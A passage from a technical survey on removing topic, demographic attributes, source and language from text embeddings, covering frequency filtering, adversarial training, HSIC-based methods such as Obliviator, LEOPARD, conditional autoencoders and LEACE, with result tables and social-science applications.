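| High-pass | 0.79 | −1.91 | 1.91 | −0.79 |

The low-pass signal falls steadily and the high-pass signal contains the jumps. Together they add up to the original.

Tamkin and colleagues divided the coefficients for 512-token texts into five bands. The cycle lengths below are calculated from the formula, in which a wave repeats every 2N/k tokens, and are about four times as long as those the paper lists.

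| Band | k | Tokens per cycle | Intended scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024, or constant | Document |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | Paragraph |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | Sentence |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | Clause |
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | Word |

"Language Through a Prism" filtered BERT's vectors to one frequency band at a time and trained a linear probe to classify each token. Of the bands, the high one was best for part of speech, though worse than the unfiltered vectors. The middle band was best for dialogue acts (such as whether an utterance is an apology) and about as good as the unfiltered vectors. For topic, the low band was much better than the unfiltered vectors.

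*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) repeated the part-of-speech and topic tests. The low band raised topic accuracy from 41.3% to 71.2%. Filtering spreads existing topic information across a document's word vectors but can't create any. For example, the vector for "the" contains little information about the document's subject until the filter mixes in some of the document's average.

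They also replaced the fixed bands with a filter that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each frequency. It reached 72.1% on topic and 95.9% on part of speech, 5.2 points better than the best fixed band. The part-of-speech filter gave weight to some low frequencies, so even a word-level property depends partly on the wider context. Across six languages, the filters learned for the same task overlapped by 94% to 98%.

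Tamkin and colleagues also built the filters into BERT as a "prism layer", which divides the 768 numbers in each vector into five groups and restricts each group to one band. They then trained the model further to predict missing words. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Vectors | Topic | Dialogue act | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with the same extra training | 32.2 | 47.1 | 95.9 |
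| BERT with prism layer | 51.0 | 54.0 | 94.4 |
| Its low-frequency group only | 45.1 | – | 16.8 |
| Its high-frequency group only | 5.3 | – | 84.1 |

The last row is the best evidence that filtering can remove topic. With 20 topics, an accuracy of 5.3% is close to the 5% expected from guessing, while most of the part-of-speech information remains.

But this probe is applied to one token at a time. A classifier that recognised words such as "goalie" from their high-frequency vectors and then counted them could presumably still work out the topic. Later work makes this more plausible. *FourierSampler* (2026) found that nouns had the strongest high-frequency component of any part of speech in a language model's vectors, while conjunctions and prepositions were mostly low-frequency.

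### Slow and fast features

A filter treats every number in a vector the same way. Newer methods use sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from a long list. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets aside some of the features in advance and trains their values to stay similar from one token to the next.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how slowly each feature changes. Feature j has a running state h_j, which a new activation a_j updates at each token t:

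h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

With λ = 0.9, a single activation of 1 adds 0.1 to the state and still contributes 0.035 ten tokens later. With λ = 0.1, it adds 0.9 and has almost vanished after three tokens.

Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects into one text and trained a linear probe to identify the current subject. The features that changed most slowly across the text worked nearly as well as features chosen with the help of subject labels. Someone without topic labels could therefore try removing topic by deleting these slow features, although Luo and colleagues only used them to identify the subject.

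### Topic or a labelled attribute

SAL or LEACE is better suited than frequency filtering to removing a labelled attribute such as gender. An author's gender stays the same throughout a text, as do the text's source, its language and often its sentiment, so a filter that removes gender would also remove information about the others. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the filters learned for sentiment and topic were almost identical. A high-pass filter strong enough to remove one would therefore remove most of the other.

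Whether high-pass filtering is a suitable way to remove topic depends partly on what the researcher is comparing. It suits studies of words or clauses, such as how speakers use a grammatical construction whatever they are talking about. Tamkin and colleagues suggest it to social scientists who want to remove topic, but did not test it in such a study. It is unsuitable for comparing whole documents by the average of their token vectors. That average is f₀ divided by the number of tokens, so a filter that deletes f₀ turns every document's embedding into zeros.

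A researcher working with whole documents can use topic proportions, if she has them, as the labels in SAL. If she has no labels, she can delete the top principal components of the document vectors, but she should first read the documents at each end of a component to see what it separates. The leading component often separates sources or languages instead of topics, and in a single-source collection it could just as well reflect the ideology she wants to measure.

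## Adversarial training and other nonlinear removal

Adversarial training removes an attribute by training the embedding network against a second network that predicts the attribute from the embeddings. The second network can be nonlinear, so the method can in principle hide patterns that a linear projection leaves. It works for any labelled attribute, including topic.

### Three networks and one loss

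The set-up has three parts:

1. An encoder h turns a text x into a vector h(x).
2. A task classifier c predicts the task label y, such as positive or negative sentiment, from that vector.
3. An adversary a predicts the attribute z from the same vector.

The adversary's training minimises its own loss, L(a(h(x)), z). The training of the encoder and the task classifier minimises

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z)

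Because of the minus sign, training favours vectors on which the adversary does badly, and λ sets how strongly. Without the first term, the encoder could defeat the adversary by giving every text the same vector.

In practice, people train all three networks together using a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky described in 2015. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes vectors forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients that come back by −λ. Training therefore adjusts the adversary to improve its predictions and the encoder to make them worse.

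For example, suppose the gradient of the task loss for one text is (−0.4, 0.1) and the gradient of the adversary's loss is (0.2, −0.3). With λ = 1, the layer flips the second gradient to (−0.2, 0.3), so the encoder receives a total of (−0.6, 0.4). A step of 0.1 against this total moves the text's vector by (0.06, −0.04). The task loss falls by about 0.028 and the adversary's loss rises by about 0.024.

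Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, applied the idea to word analogies. Their model completes prompts such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" with a vector, and the adversary predicts that vector's gender component. The model can remove one direction from its output vectors. This amounts to a projection, as in hard debiasing, but the model learns the direction during training.

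### What a fresh classifier recovered

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an attribute is gone once the adversary fails to predict it. They used two collections of tweets, each with about 160,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The race labels in the first collection were actually dialect labels, African American or Standard American English, which an earlier project had inferred from each author's location and words. The second collection had the gender and age group of 436 users, taken from their names, photographs and LinkedIn profiles.

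The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and returns one vector. It learned to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The researchers based the sentiment labels on emojis, which they then deleted from the text. Every label was split evenly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy dropped to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call the attacker, on its vectors. In the sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The attacker, which had the same design and used the same tweets, had an accuracy of 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was 59.7%.

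The table gives the results for all four experiments, in percent.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

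Adversarial training removed more than half of the race signal in the sentiment experiment, but hardly any of the gender signal. Overfitting doesn't explain the leakage, because the encoder's representations leaked the attributes even for the tweets it was trained on. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%.

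None of the stronger adversaries tested stopped the leakage completely, and no setting was best for every attribute. Larger networks helped with gender and age but not with race. Raising λ to 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the task.

### Why a beaten adversary proves little

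An adversary can fail because the encoder keeps changing. Suppose one number in the vector is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the adversary has learned that a positive number means a man. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong every time, although the vectors contain as much gender information as before. By the time the adversary has learned the new rule, the encoder may have changed again, so the adversary's accuracy can average 50% indefinitely. An attacker trains on the finished vectors, so it can learn the final rule.

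Rare words seem to be part of the problem too. Elazar and Goldberg used ten attackers to predict each tweet's race label. The tweets that nearly all the attackers got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which they were evenly split. If a word appears only a few times in training, the encoder has few chances to remove its association with one racial group.

It is less clear how far the leakage extends beyond this one collection. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, repeated the gender and age experiments. After adversarial training, the attackers' accuracy on authors who did not appear in the training data was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, it was mostly close to 50%, although it reached 55.1% for age on blogs.

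The attackers for the encoder trained without an adversary did not transfer well either. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had mostly learned accidental patterns in one sample of tweets, which would not bias decisions about other people. They did not retest race, where attackers probably transfer better because the labels depend partly on the words themselves. Their result weakens the evidence that these encoders leaked gender and age, but an adversary's score during training still does not prove that an attribute is gone.

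### A measure of nonlinear dependence

Later methods directly minimise a measure of dependence instead of training networks against each other. Covariance is not enough, because it misses patterns such as the one in the kernel SAL example, where men are at −2 and 2 and women at −1 and 1.

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) extends covariance to nonlinear relationships. It measures the covariance between smooth functions of the embedding, such as distance from zero, and functions of the attribute, then sums the squares of these covariances. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are statistically independent, in which case no classifier can predict the attribute from the embedding better than a constant guess.

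A program can calculate HSIC without listing any functions, by comparing every pair of texts:

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ K̄_ij L̄_ij

K_ij is the similarity of embeddings i and j, which a Gaussian kernel sets to 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. L_ij can be 1 if the two texts have the same attribute value and 0 if they don't. The bars mean that each matrix has had its row and column averages subtracted. HSIC is large when texts from the same group have more similar embeddings than texts from different groups.

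With two equally large groups, the formula becomes

HSIC = (sum of K over same-group pairs − sum of K over different-group pairs) / 2n²

In the example, with K = exp(−distance²) and each point's pair with itself included, the sums are 4.04 and 1.47, so HSIC is 2.57/32 = 0.08. If an encoder moved the men to −1 and 1, both sums would be 4.07 and HSIC would be zero. The vectors would still show whether each person started on the negative or the positive side.

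### Obliviator: removal in small steps

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses HSIC both to remove the attribute and to keep other information. Its method, Obliviator, repeats two steps on finished embeddings.

First, it trains a small network to produce new vectors v from the current ones, x_now. The training minimises

HSIC(v, z) − τ₁ HSIC(v, x) − τ₂ HSIC(v, x_now) − τ₃ HSIC(v, y)

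The first term measures dependence on the attribute. The others reward dependence on the original embeddings x, the current vectors and, if available, the task labels y. The weights τ set the relative importance of the terms.

Second, it looks for functions of v that have zero covariance with the attribute but vary strongly with the information worth keeping. The values of the best functions become the input to the next round. This step makes that information easier for the next network to find and preserve.

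The repetition matters because, when Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the same loss, accuracy on gender and profession fell at first and then levelled off while gender could still be predicted.

A related test showed that weak probes can be misleading. After removal with a single four-layer network, neural probes predicted gender no better than chance, but another classifier, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, was right about 80% of the time. Once the researchers compressed the vectors, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine. The gender information had remained after removal, in a form that the neural probes had trouble learning. For their main results, the researchers therefore ran ten probes of both kinds and reported the highest accuracy.

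### What full removal cost

Most papers report one result per method. Akbari and colleagues instead measured accuracy on the attribute and the task after each round, which gives a curve of how much task accuracy is lost as leakage falls. They compared Obliviator with INLP, kernel SAL, an adversarial method, and FaRM and KRaM, which both train a network to spread out the vectors within each group.

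On BERT embeddings, Obliviator brought attribute accuracy close to chance and had the highest task accuracy at every level of leakage. The best earlier method left attribute accuracy 8 to 12 points above chance on ordinary BERT embeddings, and 12 to 14 points above when BERT was fine-tuned on the task. Task labels helped Obliviator most in the later rounds, when the remaining attribute information was harder to separate from task information.

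How much removal lowers accuracy on other tasks depends heavily on the data used to fit the method. In one test, Obliviator removed race from tweet embeddings until probes predicted it correctly 55% of the time. When race and sentiment were balanced in the data, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

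Removing the last few points of leakage takes most of the computing time. On BERT biographies, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.4% to 70%, but needed 324 seconds to get from 60% to chance. The whole run took about eight minutes. It took 73 minutes when BERT had been further trained to predict professions, and 98 minutes when Obliviator also used the profession labels.

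Akbari and colleagues found that removing gender reduced profession accuracy less in stronger language models. GPT-2's curves looked like BERT's, but profession accuracy held up better with Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-7B. With DeepSeek and profession labels, it declined only mildly even as gender accuracy approached chance. They suggest that stronger models separate gender from profession more cleanly, so the lost accuracy partly reflects the model and not just a real-world link between gender and profession. The models also differ in other ways, including the size of their vectors, which have 768 numbers in BERT and 4,096 in DeepSeek.

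### Density matching with a projection

Nonlinear information can also be removed by a linear projection, if it deletes enough directions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection after which the two groups' vectors have the same distribution, not just the same average. They measure the difference between the groups by the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean K within group 1 + mean K within group 2 − 2 × mean K between the groups

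When the attribute has two values and HSIC compares labels only as same or different, this equals HSIC multiplied by a constant. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions match.

LEOPARD keeps r directions, where the user chooses r. It learns a matrix U with r columns by minimising MMD² between the projected groups, plus a penalty that pushes the columns to be perpendicular and of length one. The projection is P = UUᵀ. Because the columns meet these conditions only approximately, the program finally replaces P with the nearest exact projection.

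Projection is a crude way to remove nonlinear patterns. If the embeddings for men lie at −2 and 2 along some direction and those for women at −1 and 1, a neural network could move the men's to −1 and 1, but a projection can only delete the whole direction.

Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results when they first applied an orthogonal version of LEACE to remove the difference in averages, then matched the distributions in the remaining directions. The table shows their results on BERT embeddings of biographies, in percent. Always guessing the most common class would be right 53.5% of the time for gender and 33.5% for profession.

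| Method | Directions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | – | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | – | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD | 10 | 58.8 | 53.4 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |

The combined method kept far more profession information than FaRM or KRaM at a similar level of gender leakage, but it had deleted 618 of BERT's 768 directions, leaving 150. The gender accuracies come from a standard neural probe, so a wider range of probes might have found more leakage.

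The method did worse at removing race from tweets. Even after cutting the vectors from 300 directions to 15, a probe could still predict race with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. With KRaM, race accuracy was lower, at 53.7%, and sentiment accuracy was higher, at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute their method's weaker result to the limits of linear maps when the attribute is encoded nonlinearly.

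There is no formula for choosing r. The suggested approach is to set a limit on leakage and keep as many directions as possible within it. The method also requires an attribute with separate groups, so it can't remove a continuous quantity such as a topic proportion.

### An autoencoder that is told the attribute

An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses its input into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the input from that code. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also give the decoder the attribute's value. The encoder then has no need to store the attribute, but the code must contain everything else required to reconstruct the embedding. The training loss has two terms:

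‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), z)

Here e is the encoder, d is the decoder and z is the attribute. The 512-number code e(x) replaces the original embedding.

For example, suppose the first number in an embedding is job content plus three times gender, and the second is gender, coded +1 for men and −1 for women. A man with job content 2 has the embedding (5, 1). The encoder can subtract three times the second number from the first and store only the result, 2. The decoder can restore (5, 1) from the stored 2 if it is also given gender +1. If it were given −1 instead, it would produce (−1, −1), the embedding of a woman with the same job content. The trained decoder can therefore also convert embeddings from one group to the other.

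Simai and colleagues base their guarantee on an identity for codes that are independent of the attribute:

I(x; code) = H(x | z) − H(x | code, z)

The left side is the information the code holds about the embedding. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the embedding once the attribute is known, which no encoder can change. The second term is the uncertainty that remains when the code is also known. If the decoder reconstructs every embedding perfectly, the second term is zero, so no other code independent of the attribute can hold more information about the embedding.

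This result describes an ideal that training may not reach. The full theory also assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of the attribute, which is not true of biographies if women are more often nurses. In a simulation where Simai and colleagues gradually broke this assumption, the method kept the attribute hidden but lost more and more of the information that overlapped with it.

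The table compares profession accuracy at similar levels of gender accuracy, in percent. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels. The autoencoder did not use these labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy after removal | Profession, before | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56 | 80.5 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | about 58 | – | 70 | 56–65 |
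| DeepSeek-7B | about 57 | 84.8 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63 | 83.4 | 81 | 66–74 |

The autoencoder kept more profession information with every model, but these figures only partly support the claim that stronger models lose less. The autoencoder lost about 6 points with BERT and 9 with DeepSeek. It lost only about 2 with Llama, but more gender information remained. Obliviator's better version lost less with DeepSeek than with BERT, but its worse version lost more.

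Simai and colleagues also tested for remaining statistical dependence between the code and race in tweets. The test never detected dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 it did so in 13 of 20 samples from the mention task and 10 of 20 from the sentiment task. The code was therefore still weakly dependent on race. For the original BERT vectors, the test detected dependence every time, even with 1,000 tweets.

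### Compared with linear projection

LEACE is faster and more predictable than any of the nonlinear methods, but it protects only against linear classifiers.

| Method | Fitting | Task labels | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | One pass through the data | Not needed | Exact against linear classifiers, on the fitting data |
| Adversarial training | Trains the encoder; unstable with a strong adversary | Needed | None |
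| LEACE, then LEOPARD | Gradual training of one matrix | Not needed | Same as LEACE; none against nonlinear classifiers |
| Obliviator | Repeated training, 8 to 98 minutes on BERT biographies | Optional | Full independence if HSIC reaches zero, which training may not achieve |
| Conditional autoencoder | One training run, about 9 minutes on BERT biographies | Not needed | Full independence and the most information kept, under ideal conditions |

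The times come from different graphics cards. Simai and colleagues estimate that Obliviator would take 25 minutes on BERT biographies without profession labels, about three times as long as Akbari and colleagues report on older hardware. The autoencoder's speed advantage may therefore also depend on Obliviator's settings.

Replacing the adversary with HSIC makes training more stable because a fixed formula measures the dependence, so no second network has to be retrained as the encoder changes. The result is still uncertain because Obliviator and the autoencoder both estimate HSIC from a finite sample and approximate the kernel to save memory.

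LEACE and LEOPARD leave each vector in its original space, so existing models can still use it, even if less accurately. Obliviator and the autoencoder's encoder produce vectors in a new space, so any classifier or search index that uses them has to be rebuilt.

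## Removing topic, source and language in social-science work

When social scientists pool texts from several sources or languages, the texts tend to cluster by source or language instead of content, as in the earlier example of senators' tweets and bill summaries.

Topic models had this problem too. Thompson and Mimno (2018), in *Authorless Topic Models*, observed that the strongest patterns in a combined collection often reproduce its known structure. Their solution depends on the vocabulary of the texts, so it doesn't carry over to embeddings, where no single number corresponds to a word.

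### Erasing source and language

Fan and colleagues tested whether linear erasure solves the problem for embeddings. They used ten encoders with 23 million to 560 million parameters and labelled every text with its source or language. They fitted LEACE, the projection that removes all covariance with a label while moving the vectors as little as possible. They fitted it without information about which texts had similar content.

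Some of the tests involved clustering newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and presidents' executive orders, which the Comparative Agendas Project sorts into 21 policy areas such as education. Fan and colleagues divided the embeddings into 21 clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups nearby vectors. They then measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common policy area in their cluster.

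In other tests, the program had to search for a given text's partner. The partner was another publisher's summary of the same US Supreme Court case, a summary of the same Swiss ruling in another language, or a news article about a similar event in another language. Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the partner comes first.

The table shows a selection of the results, in percent.

| Texts | Encoder | Measure | Before | After |
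|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | GIST-small | Purity | 38.0 | 54.9 |
| Executive orders and newspapers | E5-small | Purity | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Supreme Court cases, Wikipedia and LexisNexis | E5-small | Recall@1 | 17.6 | 35.3 |
| News, English and other languages | E5-small | Recall@1 | 31.8 | 55.4 |
| Swiss rulings, German and Italian | E5-large | Recall@1 | 17.5 | 82.6 |
| Swiss rulings, German and Italian | MiniLM | Recall@1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

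Purity rose for all ten encoders and every combination of sources, though sometimes only slightly. Search also improved in every case except one, where it was already perfect.

The largest gains came from removing language. E5-large evidently represented the content of the Swiss rulings well, but the difference between German and Italian outweighed it. MiniLM, which is not a multilingual encoder, still found almost none of the partners after erasure. Removing language can only reveal similarities that the encoder already represents.

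The embeddings of short Supreme Court summaries that contained little beyond the ruling changed most. Those of summaries with more facts, context and quotations changed least. A short summary gives the encoder few details to match, so the publisher's style probably has more influence on its embedding.

Erasure helped most when the unwanted attribute dominated the embeddings. For each search dataset, Fan and colleagues measured the share of variation along the first principal component, which often separates sources or languages. This share correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in Recall@1. The correlation may exaggerate the link, because starting scores are likely to be lower when language or source dominates, and the same gain is a larger percentage of a lower score.

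Deleting the first principal component can work as well as LEACE, but only if that component represents the source. When E5-small matched Wikipedia summaries with LexisNexis ones, deleting the component gave a Recall@1 of 35.6%, against 35.3% with LEACE. With MiniLM, deleting it left Recall@1 at 23.1%, while LEACE raised it to 31.3%.

Using LEACE to remove the source did not improve search on English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which had only a handful of articles. With 50 sources, LEACE may have to delete as many as 49 directions. The average embedding of a source with three articles also depends heavily on what those articles are about, so deleting the direction that distinguishes that source can remove content. Fan and colleagues suggest first merging small sources into broader groups, such as local and national newspapers.

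The large gains on court rulings may not extend to every kind of search. In 2024, Huang and colleagues used LEACE to remove language from embeddings for multilingual search and got mixed results. Fan and colleagues suggest that erasure may help less when comparing a short query with a document than when comparing two documents. They also removed language from one of the best encoders and tested it on 28 standard tasks of matching sentences with their translations. A few scores rose sharply, but more than half changed by less than 0.01.

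### When sources cover different subjects

The argument for why erasure works assumes that content and source are uncorrelated. In the model from the introduction, x = B_z z + B_c c + B_u u + ε, where z is the content and c the recorded confounder. If c has no correlation with the other parts, the covariance that LEACE removes is

Cov(x, c) = B_c Cov(c)

Deleting these directions removes the confounder's whole contribution, B_c c, from every embedding. The dot product of two texts' embeddings then no longer depends on the texts' sources. It can still depend on unrecorded confounders, such as a change in the collection method.

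If senators tweet about some subjects more than they legislate on them, the covariance has a second part:

Cov(x, c) = B_z Cov(z, c) + B_c Cov(c)

LEACE now deletes a mixture of content and source. In the earlier example with tweets and bills, the first number in each embedding was +1 for immigration and −1 for farming, and the second was +2 for a tweet and −2 for a bill.

If tweets and bills cover the two subjects equally often, their averages differ only in the second number, so removal deletes only that number. If instead three-quarters of the tweets and one-quarter of the bills are about immigration, the average tweet is (0.5, 2) and the average bill is (−0.5, −2). Their difference, (1, 4), is the direction to delete. The table shows how far an immigration tweet is from other texts after an orthogonal projection.

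| Distance from an immigration tweet to | An immigration bill | A farming tweet | A farming bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.47 |
| After, with equal coverage | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| After, with unequal coverage | 0.97 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

Removal helps in both cases, because it leaves the immigration tweet closer to the immigration bill than to the farming tweet. But with unequal coverage, the tweet is equally close to both bills. LEACE would produce the same tie, because here it differs from orthogonal projection only in scale.

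Fan and colleagues acknowledge that erasure can distort content correlated with the source. This is largely not a problem for the Swiss rulings, because the dataset has summaries of the same rulings in each language and the unpaired texts came from dropping one member of a pair at random, so no language had systematically different subject matter. Tweets and bills may cover different subjects, so a researcher using them should compare how often each source covers each subject before expecting similar gains.

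### Guessing a writer's native language

Topic is harder to remove than source because texts rarely come with topic labels. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Topics to Avoid*, where they trained a classifier to predict a writer's native language from their English. They wanted it to rely on how the writer used English, but a person who mentions Helsinki is more likely to be Finnish, so a classifier can do well without learning anything about how Finns write.

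They first trained an ordinary network to identify a writer's native language, using Reddit posts by native speakers of ten languages. It was right 52.5% of the time on forums about Europe, where the training posts came from, but only 25.7% of the time on other forums, against 10% for guessing. The words most strongly associated with each language were almost all geographical or political, although the list for Finnish also included "sauna" and "Nokia".

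To get topic labels, Kumar and colleagues scored every word by how much more common it was among speakers of one language than among the others, using a measure called log-odds. They then combined the scores of a text's words:

p(topic y | text) ∝ Π p(word | y), where p(word | y) ∝ σ(log-odds of the word for y)

Each native language has its own topic, so the topic labels overlap heavily with the native languages the classifier has to predict. A post full of words like "Helsinki" gets a high probability for the "Finnish" topic, whoever wrote it. If Finns also overuse a certain preposition, that preposition raises the "Finnish" score too, and removing the topic could remove evidence of the writer's native language.

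The removal is a form of adversarial training that takes turns between the networks:

1. Train the encoder and the native-language classifier as usual.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a new topic predictor on its vectors.
3. Freeze the topic predictors. Train the encoder and the classifier to identify the native language, while pushing a topic predictor to give every topic the same probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

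With only one topic predictor, the encoder kept the topic information but encoded it differently, and the predictor recovered it in the next round. Kumar and colleagues therefore kept all the earlier predictors and picked one at random at each update in step 3, which makes it harder for the encoder to switch back to an old encoding.

They also used essays by applicants to study in the United States, who had eleven different native languages among them. The essays answered eight set prompts. In tests on a new prompt, the training data included no essays on that prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent. LDA is a standard topic model.

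| Method | Essays, familiar prompts | Essays, new prompt | Reddit, familiar forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| Alternating training, LDA topics | 59.1 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| Alternating training, log-odds topics | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

On the essays, the full method improved accuracy on new prompts by about two points with almost no downside. On Reddit, it did better than the other adversarial methods, but the classifier with no removal was the most accurate on other forums. So the paper's claim that the method generalises better holds for the essays but not for Reddit.

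A likely reason is that country names are useful clues on every forum. When Kumar and colleagues hid the 20 words most associated with each language, the original classifier's accuracy on other forums fell from 25.7% to 21.0%. Finns presumably mention Finland more often than others, even when discussing cooking. "Finland" is therefore a legitimate clue for someone who only wants to identify native speakers of Finnish, but a confounder for a linguist who wants to know how Finnish affects people's English.

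The method changed which words the classifier relied on. Before, the words with the highest attention weights were country and language names. Afterwards, they were mostly function words such as "the", "in" and "of". However, "Greece", "Romania" and "France" still ranked near the top on a second measure of each word's influence, so some topic information remained.

### Topics that go with emotions

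The way researchers collect emotion datasets can link topics to emotions. When researchers ask people to describe a sad event, for example, many write about a death. A classifier trained on these descriptions may then label any text about a funeral as sad, even if the writer is proud of having organised it.

*Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (Wegge and Klinger, 2023) measured this effect in five datasets. Wegge and Klinger used a topic model to sort each dataset into 8 to 13 topics, then repeatedly trained a classifier, leaving out a different topic each time. A classifier that relies on topic should do worse on the missing topic than on those in its training data. They then repeated the test with gradient reversal, which trains the encoder against a topic predictor. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

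| Dataset | Familiar topics | New topic | New topic, with gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR, descriptions of emotional events | 68 | 59 | 65 |
| ENVENT, descriptions of emotional events | 55 | 51 | 54 |
| ENISEAR, descriptions of emotional events | 74 | 69 | 68 |
| TALES, fairy tales | 85 | 84 | 82 |
| SSEC, tweets on political subjects | 47 | 46 | 23 |

Gradient reversal helped most on ISEAR, where the classifier originally had the most trouble with new topics. But it halved the score on the political tweets, and the average score on new topics fell from 62 to 58.

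Wegge and Klinger suggest that the tweet classifier depended too much on topic to work without it. That is hard to reconcile with its original scores, which were almost the same on new and familiar topics. The adversarial training may instead have failed, as gradient reversal did for Kumar and colleagues. In either case, it is useful to first test a classifier on a topic left out of training. If it already does about as well on new topics as on familiar ones, there is little to gain from removing topic.

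The classifier depended even more on topic when it had to predict how people judged an event, such as whether they felt in control of it. Gradient reversal lowered the average score on new topics from 66 to 51. Topic is part of the evidence for these judgments. Someone describing the covid pandemic, for example, probably felt it was out of their control, and a classifier can't use that clue once topic is removed.

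A topic model can also produce topics that are too close to the target. Two of the ten ISEAR topics were "shame" and "fear", which were also emotions the classifier had to recognise. Anyone using estimated topics should read the most typical words in each topic before removing it.

### Comparing judges on different cases

If topic labels exist, there is a simpler way to remove topic than training a network. Ash and Chen (2018), in *Case Vectors*, wanted to compare how US judges write and reason, but judges sit on different courts, in different years, and hear different kinds of cases. They therefore subtracted the average vector of similar cases from each case:

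centred vector = case vector − average vector of cases from the same court, topic and year

The data covered US Supreme Court and federal appeals court opinions from 1887 to 2013, in seven broad topics. Doc2Vec, a relative of word2vec, learned a vector of 200 numbers for each opinion. Averaging the centred vectors of all the opinions a judge wrote gave one vector per judge.

Centring makes the average case vector zero for every combination of court, topic and year. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, so no linear classifier trained in the usual way can recover the combination from the centred vectors. Unlike a projection, centring doesn't delete any directions, but it requires the court, topic and year of every new document.

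The results depended heavily on what was subtracted. When Ash and Chen compared Supreme Court justices, they removed topic and year but not court. Most pairs of recent justices had very similar vectors, and Antonin Scalia was slightly closer to the more liberal David Souter (0.967) than to his fellow conservative Clarence Thomas (0.958). The justices probably looked alike because their vectors still shared whatever distinguishes Supreme Court opinions from those of other courts.

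The comparison of appeals judges also removed court, and its results were more plausible. The judge most similar to Richard Posner was Frank Easterbrook, with a cosine of 0.66. Both are known for using economic analysis in their opinions.

Ash and Chen centred the judge vectors by court, topic and year, then plotted them in two dimensions and coloured them by party. Democrats and Republicans were randomly mixed. Ash and Chen suggest that judges' language may not be very political, or that the vectors may be too crude to capture ideology. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a difference that a probe would find in the full vectors.

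Judges born in different decades formed separate groups, which seems to show that centring left some differences between judges intact. Ash and Chen write that they also centred these vectors by year, so changes in legal language over time can't explain the groups. But the plot's title lists only court and topic. If the title is correct, the groups may simply reflect older judges having written their opinions earlier.

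Centring itself may also have removed some of the difference between the parties. If most judges on a court in a given year belong to one party, the average for that court and year contains much of that party's typical language, and subtracting the average removes that language. Ash and Chen do not show a plot by party without centring, so their results can't rule this out.

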